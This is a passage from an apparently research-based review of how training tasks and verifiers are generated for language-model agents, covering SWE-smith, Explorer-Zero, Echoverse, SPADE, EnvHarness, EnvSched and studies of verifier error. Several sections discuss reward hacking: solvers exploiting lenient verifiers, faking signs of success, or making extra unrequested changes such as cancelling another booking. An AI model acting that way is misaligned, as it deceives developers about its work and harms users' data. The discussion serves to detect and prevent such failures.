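Liu and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the documents ensure factual accuracy, because SPICE's validity check covers only the format of a question and its answer. The passage may contain an error, or the proposer may misread it or miscalculate from it. A question can also depend on the passage, which the solver doesn't see. "How many people took part in the survey?" may have a clear answer in the document, but the solver can't know which survey the question is about.

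### Breaking a repository that works

The programming benchmark SWE-bench consists of bugs and missing features that programmers dealt with in the past. Extending it is laborious because each task may need a different old version of a repository, with matching versions of everything the code depends on. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) instead get the current version of a repository running once and then break it in many ways to create tasks.

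Suppose, for example, that an online shop's code grants free shipping if `total >= 50`, and one of its tests checks that an order for exactly $50 ships free.

1. An agent installs the repository and runs its tests. The test for the $50 order passes.
2. A program changes >= to >.
3. The tests run again, and the one for the $50 order now fails. SWE-smith keeps the change because it broke a test. It would have discarded a change that broke none.
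4. A language model receives the change, the failing test and the error output. It writes a bug report complaining that customers who spend exactly $50 have to pay for shipping, and adds a few lines of code that reproduce the problem.
5. The solver receives the broken repository and the report, and its repair counts as correct if the tests pass again.

The repository's tests show both that the bug exists and that the solver has fixed it, so no model has to write a verifier.

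SWE-smith creates bugs in several ways. A program can change the code by fixed rules, as in the example, or a language model can add a bug on request. A model can also rewrite a function from its description, which often introduces bugs by accident. In another method, a model takes a change that programmers once made and tries to undo it in the current code. SWE-smith can also combine several bugs into one task.

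Yang and colleagues compared the individual methods by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful repairs from each and testing it on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of the bug | Share of attempts that broke a test | Tasks | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing a past change | 33.8% | 2,344 | 9.2% |
| Rewriting a function | 35.0% | 4,173 | 8.8% |
| Changing code by fixed rules | 40.2% | 15,641 | 8.6% |
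| Adding a bug on request | 56.0% | 17,887 | 5.7% |
| Combining bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | not tested |

Bugs that a model added on request were the least useful for training, even though they broke tests more often than any other kind of single bug. The top three scores are too close together to rank, so fixed rules produced training data about as good as a language model's, at almost no cost. The model was more useful for writing bug reports. In another comparison, training with generated reports gave a score of 7.7 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent for the original reports.

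The collection has 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories. It cost $1,360 to produce and took about 20 hours of human work, partly because a person had to check each installation. Tasks from the same repository share one environment, which greatly reduces storage. The researchers used the tasks only for imitation learning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,016 successful repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trained model solved 40.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, 33.4 points more than before and a record for open models at the time.

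A developer can also use the method to train a model for a particular codebase. Yang and colleagues trained the finished 32-billion-parameter model further on 700 repairs in SymPy, a mathematics library. Its score on later SymPy problems rose from 33.3 to 42.4 per cent, but there were only 22 of them.

Researchers disagree about whether artificial bugs are as useful as real ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports slightly worse results from SWE-smith's artificial bugs than from SWE-Gym, a much smaller collection of real repairs, and concludes that real data is inherently more effective. Yang and colleagues had found the opposite. With 500 training examples, their model scored about eight points higher than the published SWE-Gym model, but the two models used different software to work on the code. Both teams were also promoting their own datasets.

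Artificial bugs damage code that used to work, so restoring the original always solves the task. This is probably a disadvantage, because real users may also ask for something the program has never done. Undoing a past change comes closest to simulating such a request, because it can remove a whole feature.

The method also depends on how thorough the tests are. Code without tests produces no tasks, since no change to it can break a test. Even where tests exist, a wrong repair may pass them. If the shop's tests check only orders of $49, $50 and $100, a solver can write `total > 49` and pass them all, but an order of $49.50 will then ship free.

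In self-play SWE-RL, the same model inserts bugs and learns to repair them, so no stronger model has to supply solutions. (The earlier SWE-RL instead rewards a repair for resembling the programmers' own.) The method relies on bugs being easier to insert than to repair. A model can introduce a bug by changing one symbol, then have to search the whole repository for it. But if the model is rewarded more for bugs that it often fails to repair, it may learn to write strange ones. For example, a function that fails only for orders of exactly $731.17 would be hard to diagnose, but programmers rarely make that kind of mistake.

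### Exploring software that already runs

Generators that start from software that already runs don't have to write the tools or the data. A model tries out the software and turns what it finds into tasks. In Self-Challenging Agents, a model with access to the tools writes an instruction, a program to verify the result, an example solution and several failing cases. *Explorer-Zero* uses this method as a baseline.

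The failing cases could expose a flaw like the one in the verifier that ignores colour. If the instruction is to buy a red mug and one of the failing cases is buying a blue one, that verifier will accept the case, and a program can then reject the task automatically. But the same model writes all four parts, so if it omits the colour check from the verifier, it may also omit the blue mug from the failing cases.

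In Explorer-Zero, the proposer has to carry out its own task. It explores the software, states what it intends to do and then does it, marking useful intermediate steps as subtasks. The system saves the state of the software after each subtask and at the end. The proposer then writes the instruction. The saved states serve as the verifier, so a model doesn't have to write one, and the proposer's own actions show that the task is possible.

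The solver gets a reward of 1 for reaching the final state, and otherwise the share of subtasks it completed. For example, if the task is to find a friend's address in the contacts, order a mug to it and record the expense, a solver that completes only the first two steps gets 2/3. Eight failed attempts can therefore get different rewards, so the model can still learn from them. By the end of training, 22 per cent of attempts got no reward, compared with 39 per cent in a version without subtasks.

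*Explorer-Zero* compares several ways of training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for AppWorld. Its scores are for the benchmark's normal test tasks, while SynthAPI was evaluated on the harder ones.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| R-Zero, with a vote on the final state | 47.3% |
| Self-Challenging Agents | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 59.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | 62.7% |
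| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 69.2% |

Explorer-Zero came within three points of training on human-written tasks. The gap was wider for a 4-billion-parameter model in two other environments, where Explorer-Zero scored 85.1 per cent against 95.7 in a simulated household and 42.9 per cent against 49.6 in a simulated science laboratory. On AppWorld, 200 steps of self-play followed by training on human-written tasks gave the best result, but the self-play steps also made the training longer.

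Explorer-Zero needed the subtasks to outperform the other two self-play methods. Without them, it completed 45.8 per cent of the AppWorld tasks, fewer than either, so exploration alone doesn't explain its lead. The comparison can't separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the extra rewards, because the proposer receives a larger reward for tasks with more subtasks.

All three self-play methods relied on apps that people had built and filled with data. The comparison provides little evidence about whether a model could have built AppWorld, but it suggests that a developer who already has such an environment may need far fewer human-written tasks. Writing the original tasks took a lot of work. According to *Explorer-Zero*, the AppWorld team reported that generating the data took five months of human effort.

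A proposer can only set tasks in the parts of the software it has found, so if it never opens the refund page, it won't write tasks about refunds. *Explorer-Zero* reports that tasks came to involve more dependent steps during training, but didn't cover a wider range of apps or functions. The proposer's average exploration also fell from about 14 turns to 7.

The proposer in Explorer-Zero has to carry out each task itself, which also limits the difficulty to what it can complete. The proposer in Absolute Zero, by contrast, can write a program whose output it can't predict. Explorer-Zero's solver may still find a task hard, since it sees only the instruction and not the steps.

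The instruction may also differ from what the proposer did. If the proposer accidentally orders two red mugs and then writes "buy a red mug", a solver that buys one will fail. The automatic filter checks that the apps and objects named in the instruction appeared in the proposer's attempt, so it wouldn't detect the wrong quantity.

### Rebuilding software that is unsuitable for training

Much of the software people use at work requires a login and changes real data. A model can't practise on someone's bank account, and nobody can reset a real mailbox after each attempt. *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research project by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, therefore builds imitations of such software, which a model operates through a browser by clicking and typing. It includes ten full applications, such as email, banking and accommodation booking. Two further environments provide practice with date pickers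 and search filters in hundreds of designs.

The imitations don't use the original programs' code. People write short descriptions of typical tasks and features, and agents expand these into a specification, a list of checkable claims and a complete application. The booking site contains public Airbnb listings and the forum has 2.55 million real comments, while other applications, such as the bank, contain invented records.

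Groups of agents then test the application, trace failures to a common cause and repair it. An application moves to the next stage when at least 95 per cent of the claims hold and no serious fault remains. Agents write tasks about existing database records and check that a user could complete them through the interface. The correct answers and expected changes come from database queries.

Every attempt runs on its own copy of the database. A language model grades it by comparing the solver's answer, or the changes in the database, with the reference. The grader doesn't receive the solver's account of what it did, so a false claim of success can't affect the grade. However, the grader ignores additional changes, so a solver that books the right room and also cancels another booking can earn full reward. AutoForge instead requires an exact match and rejects an attempt for any difference, even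 a harmless one.

A 9-billion-parameter model trained on 21,009 successful attempts by GPT-5.4 improved from 36.5 to 67.1 per cent on average across 14 sets of Echoverse tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 80.7. The trained model improved much less on real websites, from 66.5 to 71.5 per cent on the benchmark WebVoyager and from 40.5 to 43.4 on Online-Mind2Web. Pandya and colleagues point out that these benchmarks mostly involve finding information on public sites, whereas Echoverse focuses on changing data behind a login. The benchmark results therefore don't establish how well the training would carry over to a real bank or mailbox.

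In five of the applications, reinforcement learning further raised the model's score from 58.8 to 68.0 per cent on 125 tasks that it hadn't trained on. The reward combined the database check with a second model's judgment of each step, but the test score used only the database check.

Training on simpler imitations of websites can harm models. In one study, researchers built two versions of environments for a recipe site and for Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One version had short, separate tasks, and the other had tasks in which early actions affected later ones. They then tested the trained models on the real sites.

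| Training | Allrecipes | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 48% |
| Simple environments | 75% | 48% |
| Detailed environments | 85% | 65% |

The five-point drop on Allrecipes could be due to chance, because each site has only a few dozen test tasks. The gain on Hugging Face is larger, and the model trained in the detailed environments also ran out of steps less often there.

Failed attempts revealed faults in the Echoverse applications. Agents couldn't reliably set the number of guests on the booking site, and repairing this control raised the share of affected bookings that could go through from 48 to 78 per cent. In the chat application, the verifier no longer matched the data, so only 34 per cent of the tasks could be graded until the researchers' agents corrected it. After two rounds of repairs to the booking site, a model trained on it scored 38.5 per cent instead of 16.2.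 But each round had its own tasks, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from better training rather than from a test with fewer broken tasks.

This repair process finds faults through failed attempts. It found the faulty guest control because many tasks required it, but it misses features that the original descriptions leave out, such as group discounts, because their absence never causes an attempt to fail.

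## Adjusting task difficulty to the learner

Suppose a solver succeeds in half of its attempts at the red-mug task. After more training it succeeds in 19 out of 20, and it can learn little more from the task. It may also now sometimes succeed at a task it used to fail every time, such as exchanging one mug and returning another. A fixed set of tasks therefore becomes less useful during training, even if every task in it works correctly. To keep tasks useful, a generator has to adapt them to the results of the particular solver being trained.

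### The signal from a pass/fail task

Let p be the solver's pass rate on a task, and let the reward R be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average of R is p. Since R² equals R for both values, the average of R² is also p, and the variance is

p − p² = p(1 − p).

Reinforcement learning compares an attempt's reward with the average, so a success has the weight 1 − p and a failure has the weight −p. Successes make up a share p of all attempts and failures a share 1 − p. The average update is therefore

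p(1 − p) × (average direction of successes − average direction of failures),

where an attempt's direction is the parameter change that would make it more probable. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), which leaves the factor √(p(1 − p)). This is the size factor in Bay and Yearick's formula, with p in place of k/G. Both versions peak at one half. A task with a 5 per cent pass rate gives 19 per cent of the maximum signal before the division and 44 per cent after it.

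The rewards for proposers in Absolute Zero and R-Zero follow different curves:

| p | Variance p(1 − p) | Absolute Zero, exact pass rate | Absolute Zero, average with eight rollouts | R-Zero's uncertainty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In R-Zero's column, p stands for the share of votes for the most common answer, which can't fall below 0.1 with ten votes.

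The variance reward is highest when the solver completes a task half the time, but any pass rate between about 15 and 85 per cent earns the proposer at least half the maximum. The uncertainty reward peaks at the same pass rate and falls faster on both sides. Absolute Zero's reward would lead a proposer to harder tasks, since with eight rollouts it is highest at a pass rate of about 26 per cent.

One argument for favouring hard tasks in this way is that scoring tasks by variance gives the same value to pass rates of 10 and 90 per cent, although the solver can improve by 90 points on the first task and only 10 on the second. Chae and colleagues also got slightly lower accuracy with a peak at one half, which is weak evidence for this view.

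### Pass rates in commercial practice

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2 to 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 per cent, because some of the tasks at 0 per cent become learnable later. A developer might discard a task once its pass rate reaches about 70 per cent.

The lower limit makes sense only for a developer who can run many rollouts per task. At a pass rate of 2 per cent, a group of eight rollouts contains no success 85 per cent of the time, and a group of 64 still contains none 27 per cent of the time. At a pass rate of 70 per cent, the variance is still 84 per cent of its maximum, so the variance doesn't justify the upper limit. Discarding such a task is sensible if harder ones are available, since the compute could go to tasks with more room for improvement.

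### Unsupervised environment design

Researchers studied this problem before language models could write software. In unsupervised environment design, an algorithm creates training environments based on a learner's results. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to systems such as POET (2019), which used evolutionary search to vary terrain while agents learned to cope with it.

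An algorithm that earns reward whenever the learner fails will tend to build impossible environments. PAIRED (2020) avoids this by rewarding regret, the difference between a second agent's result and the learner's. If a maze has no exit, both agents score 0 and the regret is 0. If the second agent escapes and the learner doesn't, the regret is 1. The algorithm therefore earns reward only for environments that at least one agent can solve.

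These systems varied settings that people had defined, such as the dimensions of a maze. Language models can write the settings or the environment itself. In Eurekaverse (2024), a model writes code for a curriculum of robot training environments. In EnvGen (2024), a model generates and revises configurations, such as maps, for an existing simulator. In *EnvHarness* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues object that this requires new engineering for every simulator.

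### Regret measured with a hint

SPADE applies regret to complete environments. One Qwen3 model both proposes and solves them, and the second agent is the same solver given a hint.

1. The proposer receives a mathematics or science document and examples of earlier environments with high regret. It writes a game as a Python program that responds to each move.
2. A program checks that the game runs.
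3. The model reads the game's source code and writes a hint of a few sentences, which must not reveal the exact answer.
4. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The regret is the difference between the two average scores.
5. The solver trains on a set of 24 games for four rounds, and the proposer then writes a new set.

If the solver does well both with and without the hint, it has mastered the game. If it fails both ways, the game is probably too hard for it or impossible. Regret is high when the solver fails without the hint but succeeds with it. In one published game, the hint raised the average score from 0 to 1, and in another from 0.30 to 0.65.

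However, regret makes up only 40 per cent of the proposer's reward. The other 60 per cent depends on the solver's win rate without the hint, and this part is highest when that rate is between 40 and 60 per cent. A game that the solver always loses without the hint and always wins with it therefore earns at most 0.4, while a game that it wins half the time without the hint earns at least 0.6, even if the hint makes no difference.

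The win rate may account for most of the improvement in the smaller models. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the measured regret was negative for long stretches because hints sometimes misled the solver, yet these models still gained 5.2 and 5.7 points on average over eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and puzzles. The negative values also conflict with an assumption behind the paper's mathematical argument for hint-based regret, that a hint always lifts the solver to its best achievable result.

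With the 30-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues compared SPADE with several alternatives:

| Training | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE with a different reward for the proposer | 55.9 |
| SPADE without source documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without the memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
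| RLVE, 400 hand-built environments | 53.0 |
| SPADE without memory or training for the proposer | 40.5 |

Only one of the two variants without memory trains the proposer, and its solver scored 12.7 points higher. This is the paper's clearest evidence for adapting the proposer. But the untrained proposer's games left the solver 9.7 points below its starting score, so much of the difference comes from avoiding harm rather than from well-chosen difficulty.

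The variant with a different reward also weakens the case for precise calibration. It rewards environments where the solver's result differs from its recent average for the same skill, so a game the solver always wins can earn as much as one it always loses. This reward still produced 70 per cent of the full gain.

Liu and colleagues call RLVE a "fixed-environment" baseline, but its hand-written generators have adjustable difficulty levels, and the comparison used RLVE's own curriculum. SPADE's 5.3-point lead is therefore not simply the result of adjusting difficulty rather than keeping it fixed. SPADE can also invent new kinds of game, though its proposer needed outside documents to do so. Without them, it once wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row.

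Liu and colleagues found that the games became measurably harder. For example, the share of physics games that printed the relevant formula at the start fell from 25 to 5 per cent. By the end of training, the solver's win rate was between 20 and 80 per cent in roughly a third of the games, and the rest were still too easy, too hard or unusable.

A second version of SPADE writes simulated apps with tools. It raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, but only from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench. The ablations cover only the games.

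### Wrapping an environment that already works

EnvHarness leaves the original software and verifier unchanged and puts a layer of code between them and the solver. One of its examples comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household in text form, where the task is to put a clean mug on a desk. The added code can change the task in three ways:

- A "Stage" carries out some actions before the solver starts. It can make the task harder by shutting the mug in a drawer, or easier by cleaning it in advance.
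- A "Contract" changes what the solver can see or do, for instance by cutting the description of the room to two sentences.
- A "Chain" adds a second task, such as heating a potato, and both verifiers have to accept the result.

A language model writes the first two kinds of change. It looks at five of the solver's attempts at the original task, describes the solver's weaknesses and writes code that targets them. It then runs five new attempts and accepts, revises or rejects the change. This can continue for up to five rounds. The same model is both solver and designer, so the solver doesn't learn from a stronger one.

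Huang and colleagues tested how precisely the method can set difficulty on 100 ALFWorld tasks. They aimed for the solver to succeed at each task in four to six of ten attempts. Only 6 per cent of the original tasks were in this range, because the solver succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and failed nearly every time on others. After the changes, 80 per cent of the tasks were in the range.

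That figure is probably too high. Even if every task had a true success rate of one half, ten independent attempts would produce four, five or six successes only 66 per cent of the time. The researchers may have counted the same attempts they used to select the tasks, which would favour tasks that fell in this range by chance.

Most of the experiments don't train the model's parameters. Instead, the model writes short pieces of advice based on its practice attempts and consults them in later tasks.

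| Source of the advice | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Original environments | 62.4 | 49.9 |
| Environments from a task generator | 62.6 (GenEnv) | 50.1 (SWE-smith) |
| EnvHarness | 68.3 | 52.6 |

The gain on ALFWorld is substantial. On SWE-bench Verified, EnvHarness led the original environments by about one standard deviation between runs, although it also led with three other models.

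Reinforcement learning produced mixed results. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the modified ALFWorld tasks reached 87.9 per cent on familiar kinds of task, compared with 81.4 per cent after training on the originals. On unfamiliar kinds it scored lower, at 88.8 per cent compared with 89.6. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, its success rate was higher, at 67.4 per cent compared with 66.0.

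Some changes make the environment give false information. One Contract for programming tasks reports that the testing tool `pytest` is missing when it isn't, and the model learned to start `pytest` another way. Another silently damages files when the model edits them with the `sed` command. The original verifier can still judge the final repair correctly, but a solver trained under these rules may learn to avoid a tool that works.

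Wrapping also sometimes fails to make a task suitably harder. In the third round of one experiment, the solver already succeeded in every trial attempt at about a third of the training tasks. Every change the designer made to these tasks either had no effect or reduced the success rate to zero.

### Choosing from a fixed pool

A developer who already has thousands of tasks can adjust difficulty without writing new ones. But measuring every task's pass rate takes many rollouts, and the results go out of date as the solver learns. *EnvSched* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts how much each task's rewards will vary.

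EnvSched links tasks that use similar tools and data in one environment. It also links tasks with a similar structure in different environments. Reassigning a consultant and moving a hospital patient to another bed, for example, both involve finding a record, checking a condition and replacing a link. The estimate for a task combines its own history with that of its neighbours:

estimate = (W × own history + λ × neighbours' average) / (W + λ).

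W grows as the solver attempts the task more often, and λ is a constant. The prediction for a task therefore relies on its neighbours at first, and mainly on the task's own results once it is familiar. In each batch of 64 tasks, half go to environments and tasks that the solver has rarely seen, and half to tasks with high predicted variance.

The pool came from EnvScaler and contained 2,550 tasks in 51 environments. EnvScaler awards partial credit, so the exact formula p(1 − p) doesn't apply, but differences between rewards still provide the signal. The scores below are for the multi-turn part of BFCLv3.

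| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Random choice, 200 steps | EnvSched, 40 steps | EnvSched, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 9.8 | 10.5 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| 4 billion | 25.4 | 28.8 | 30.2 | 31.9 |
| 8 billion | 28.9 | 33.9 | 37.7 | 37.9 |
| 30 billion | 32.9 | 33.9 | 35.0 | 37.8 |

At every model size, 40 steps with EnvSched gave a better score than 200 steps with random tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model barely improved over the next 160 steps. It may have learned all it could from the task pool, though the largest model continued to improve. On ACEBench-Agent, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.7 both before and after training with EnvSched, while training on random tasks lowered its score to 55.3.

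Better selection did not make most attempts informative. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the average variance within a task rose from 0.032 to 0.043, still far below the 0.25 of an ideal pass/fail task. Yang and colleagues report that neither predicted variance nor coverage of many environments was enough on its own.

### Hard, impossible and broken tasks

These methods treat the solver's results as a measure of difficulty, but verifier errors affect the results too. Suppose the solver really succeeds with probability c, and the verifier rejects a share a of correct attempts and accepts a share b of wrong ones. The observed pass rate is then

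p = c(1 − a) + (1 − c)b.

| Task | c | a | b | Observed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with a sound verifier | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Easy, but the verifier accepts only one rare wording of the answer | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Impossible, with a sound verifier | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Easy, but the verifier accepts only one of two red mugs | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Impossible, but the verifier accepts half the attempts | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

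A low pass rate can therefore mean a hard task or a broken verifier. Choosing tasks with a pass rate of one half is no safer, because the last two tasks have that rate and so give the maximum variance. Training on the first would teach the solver an arbitrary preference for one mug, and training on the second would teach it to exploit the verifier.

SPADE's hints help distinguish hard games from impossible ones, since no honest hint can make an impossible game solvable, but they don't help distinguish hard games from games with broken verifiers. The model that writes the hint can read the code, so for the two red mugs it might mention the one the verifier accepts. The solver would then succeed every time with the hint and half the time without it, and the proposer would earn the maximum for both regret and win rate.

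For the games, the automatic check only starts the program and tries a few moves. The tool-use version adds a language model that looks for success conditions no solver could meet. The proposer's instructions include an example of one, in which the user asks for a visit "next week" and the verifier requires a date of 22 January or later, which no tool reveals. The reviewing model may miss such errors if it makes the same assumptions as the proposer.

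EnvHarness provides better evidence that its tasks are possible. If the solver completed the original task but never completes the modified one, the modification is the likely cause. The designer's instructions are to loosen a restriction when most attempts run out of time or fail because of blocked actions. But five failed attempts don't show whether a task is impossible or just very hard, since a solver with a 10 per cent success rate on a task will fail all five attempts 59 per cent of the time. Rejecting both kinds of task discards some good ones, but this is less harmful than training on impossible ones. The method also inherits any flaws in the original verifier.

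EnvSched gives low priority to tasks whose rewards hardly vary, whether they are mastered, too hard or impossible. It occasionally retries them in case the solver has improved. Another filter can catch some false positives by replaying suspicious actions that earned a reward and removing the task if the replay confirms the problem. A verifier that rejects correct attempts at random would still produce high reward variance, so its task would get more rollouts.

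*Agent World Model* reports that its reviews found bugs blocking about half of EnvScaler's tasks. Some of EnvSched's advantage over random choice from this pool may therefore come from avoiding tasks that no solver could complete, rather than from matching difficulty to ability.

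## How generated verifiers are checked before training

Developers can't reliably tell a hard task from one with a broken verifier by looking at a solver's results, so they need to test verifiers separately, ideally before training. A common test, SynthAPI's filter, requires the verifier to reject the starting data and accept the data left by the oracle solution. This test takes little compute and needs no human reader, but it covers only two of the many states in which an attempt can end.

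### Two end states out of many

The earlier verifier that ignores colour could look like this in Python. The code is an illustration and is not part of SynthAPI. `new_orders` stands for a function that lists the orders placed during the attempt.

```python
def verify(db):
    return any("mug" in item.name.lower()
               for order in new_orders(db)
               for item in order.items)
```

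The verifier returns true if any new order contains a product with "mug" in its name. The oracle solution orders the product "Red mug", so the task passes the filter.

| End state | Correct verdict | This verifier's verdict | Does the filter try it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ordered | reject | reject | yes |
| "Red mug" ordered once | accept | accept | yes |
| "Blue mug" ordered | reject | accept | no |
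| "Red mug" ordered twice | reject | accept | no |
| "Red mug" ordered, saved address deleted | reject | accept | no |
| A different red mug ordered, listed as "Sunrise, 350 ml" | accept | reject | no |

The filter removes verifiers that accept or reject everything, but it never tests this verifier on the four end states it gets wrong. Reusing a verifier with four databases allows eight runs instead of two, but each run still uses either an untouched shop or a correct purchase.

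In their prompt for verifiers, Szot and colleagues ask only for a function that checks whether the task is successfully completed. The prompt contains nothing about duplicate orders or changes elsewhere in the database, although a verifier could look for them using SynthAPI's change log.

### The same mistake in the verifier and the solution

The filter compares the verifier with the oracle solution, so it misses mistakes that the two share. Suppose the instruction is "return the mug I bought most recently", and the model that writes the task wrongly assumes that the last order in the list is the newest. The verifier requires the mug from the last order to be returned, the oracle solution returns it, and the task passes the filter. A solver that reads the dates and returns the right mug then fails.

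This is correlated error, meaning that two parts are wrong together more often than they would be by chance. If the verifier and the oracle each misread 10 per cent of instructions independently, both are wrong on 1 per cent of tasks. If the same misreading always affects both, they are wrong together on 10 per cent, and the filter can't detect any of these cases.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) measured how much higher a model's programs score on tests the model wrote than on the true tests. When the model wrote both the test inputs and the expected outputs, its programs scored up to 40 points higher. When it supplied only random inputs and a correct program computed the outputs, the gap was at most 5 points. Most of the leniency therefore came from wrong expected outputs rather than missing test cases. The model's own tests still caught some of its errors.

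Seeing faulty code before writing tests for it seems to make the tests worse. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written after faulty code catch fewer of its faults than independent tests do.

Using one model to write the code and another to write the tests doesn't necessarily make the tests better. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) had several models repair code after a change in a software interface, and had each write tests without seeing the repairs. On average, the tests let through 16.1 per cent of wrong repairs by the same model and 18.7 per cent of those by other models. The test writer's ability mattered more than whether it had also written the repair. Tests by the small model Qwen3-8B let through 24.0 per cent of wrong repairs, compared with 7.0 per cent for tests by the experiment's separate test writer.

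These results are compatible if errors spread mainly through the text a model sees while it writes. The tests in *Accepted but Wrong* may also have differed mostly in their inputs, which *Coding Triangle* found to be the smaller problem. The first explanation suggests that writing the verifier and the oracle solution in separate sessions could help a generator more than switching models. Szot and colleagues say the oracle solution is written from the instruction, the verifier and the data, but the prompt they print doesn't contain the verifier. If the model does see the verifier, it can adapt the solution to a mistake in the verifier.

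### Error rates of generated verifiers

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers that 19 models wrote for 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks covering function calls, simulated apps and code repair. The models received each task's instruction and environment, but no reference solution. The study ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden attempts, including correct solutions that reached the goal in different ways, ordinary mistakes, and deliberate attacks such as faked signs of success.

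| Model that wrote the verifiers | Wrong attempts not rejected | Correct attempts not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.4% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.7% | 32.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7% | 43.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 10.5% | 78.9% |

The figures include verifiers that crashed or returned no verdict. All 19 models were better at rejecting wrong attempts than at accepting correct ones. Averaged over the models, verifiers accepted 79.2 per cent of correct function calls, but only 40.2 per cent of correct code repairs and 27.7 per cent of correct attempts in simulated apps and similar environments.

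Most of the false negatives came from verifiers that rejected every attempt at their task. In separate runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers did this, and they caused more than 93 per cent of the false negatives. One had to identify three office items in a retail task. Its keyword list didn't include headphones, so it found only two items and rejected all nine correct attempts. Two other verifiers that GPT-6 Astra wrote for retail tasks also left out headphones, which is another example of correlated error.

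The models could test their verifiers before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers to find out why testing hadn't caught the faults. In eight cases, the model had tested the verifier only on correct solutions that happened to meet its unjustified requirement. In the other eight, the model submitted a verifier that had never accepted a complete solution in testing.

SynthAPI's filter would remove most verifiers that reject everything, provided the oracle solution is correct. But such verifiers never accept a wrong attempt, so the remaining verifiers would have a higher false-positive rate than the full set. If a third of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers reject everything, removing them would raise the share of wrong attempts accepted from 5.4 to about 8 per cent.

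These rates may not apply directly to generated tasks. A model writes each task with an intended solution, which should make false negatives rarer than in VerifierBench. However, it may write a verifier that accepts only that solution and rejects other correct ones.

Code tests that models wrote from a written specification had similar problems. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), between 30 and 56 per cent of test suites accepted the correct human implementation, depending on which of four models wrote them. The suites rejected between 13 and 84 per cent of the wrong implementations written by the same model. Claude Fable 5's suites accepted the human implementation most often but had the lowest rejection rate, 13 per cent. That rate is imprecise because only seven repositories had a wrong Fable implementation to test.

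### Deliberately wrong solutions and fuzzing

A developer can extend the two-point filter by running solutions that should fail. For the mug task, a program can usually produce one by changing the colour, quantity or delivery address in the oracle solution. This would reveal the flaw in the example verifier without needing a model to think of the blue mug. But some changes are harmless, such as replacing one red mug with another, so a verifier that accepts an altered solution isn't always faulty.

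Altered solutions also have to be close enough to correct ones to be informative. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that its verifiers easily rejected obvious errors, so testing them only on such errors could overstate their reliability. A harder audit used numbers just inside and just outside the permitted tolerance, as well as plausible results calculated for the wrong hidden scenario. The verifiers' decisions differed from the expected ones in only 9 of 1,200 cases, but this figure covers only the kinds of error in the audit.

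Fuzzing automates the search for such cases by giving software large numbers of unusual inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran wrong answers through a deliberately flawed verifier and a stricter version of it. Answers that only the flawed one accepted pointed to a defect. Ray then added checks to the flawed verifiers one at a time:

| Kind of answer | Check added | Wrong answers accepted |
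|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | none, takes the first number in the response | 100 of 120 |
| | marked final answer | 28 |
| | no contradictory final answers | 28 |
| | narrow numerical tolerance | 0 |
| Function calls in JSON, a data format | none, looks only for required fields | 437 of 500 |
| | correct tool name | 374 |
| | correct argument values | 187 |
| | no extra fields | 124 |
| | no duplicate fields | 62 |
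| | nothing except the call itself | 0 |
| Code | none, accepts printed text as a result | 55 of 100 |
| | correct returned value | 26 |
| | additional hidden tests | 0 |

These numbers show which errors each check removes, but they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary verifiers fail, because Ray planted the flaws and chose the mix of wrong answers. The hidden tests caught programs that worked only on the visible examples.

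Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer, which a more lenient grader might allow. A stricter checker built on the SymPy mathematics library accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 per cent of all responses, while math-verify could read 90 per cent. A third checker, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty function calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. Fuzzing tests therefore need to include correct answers and count reading failures separately.

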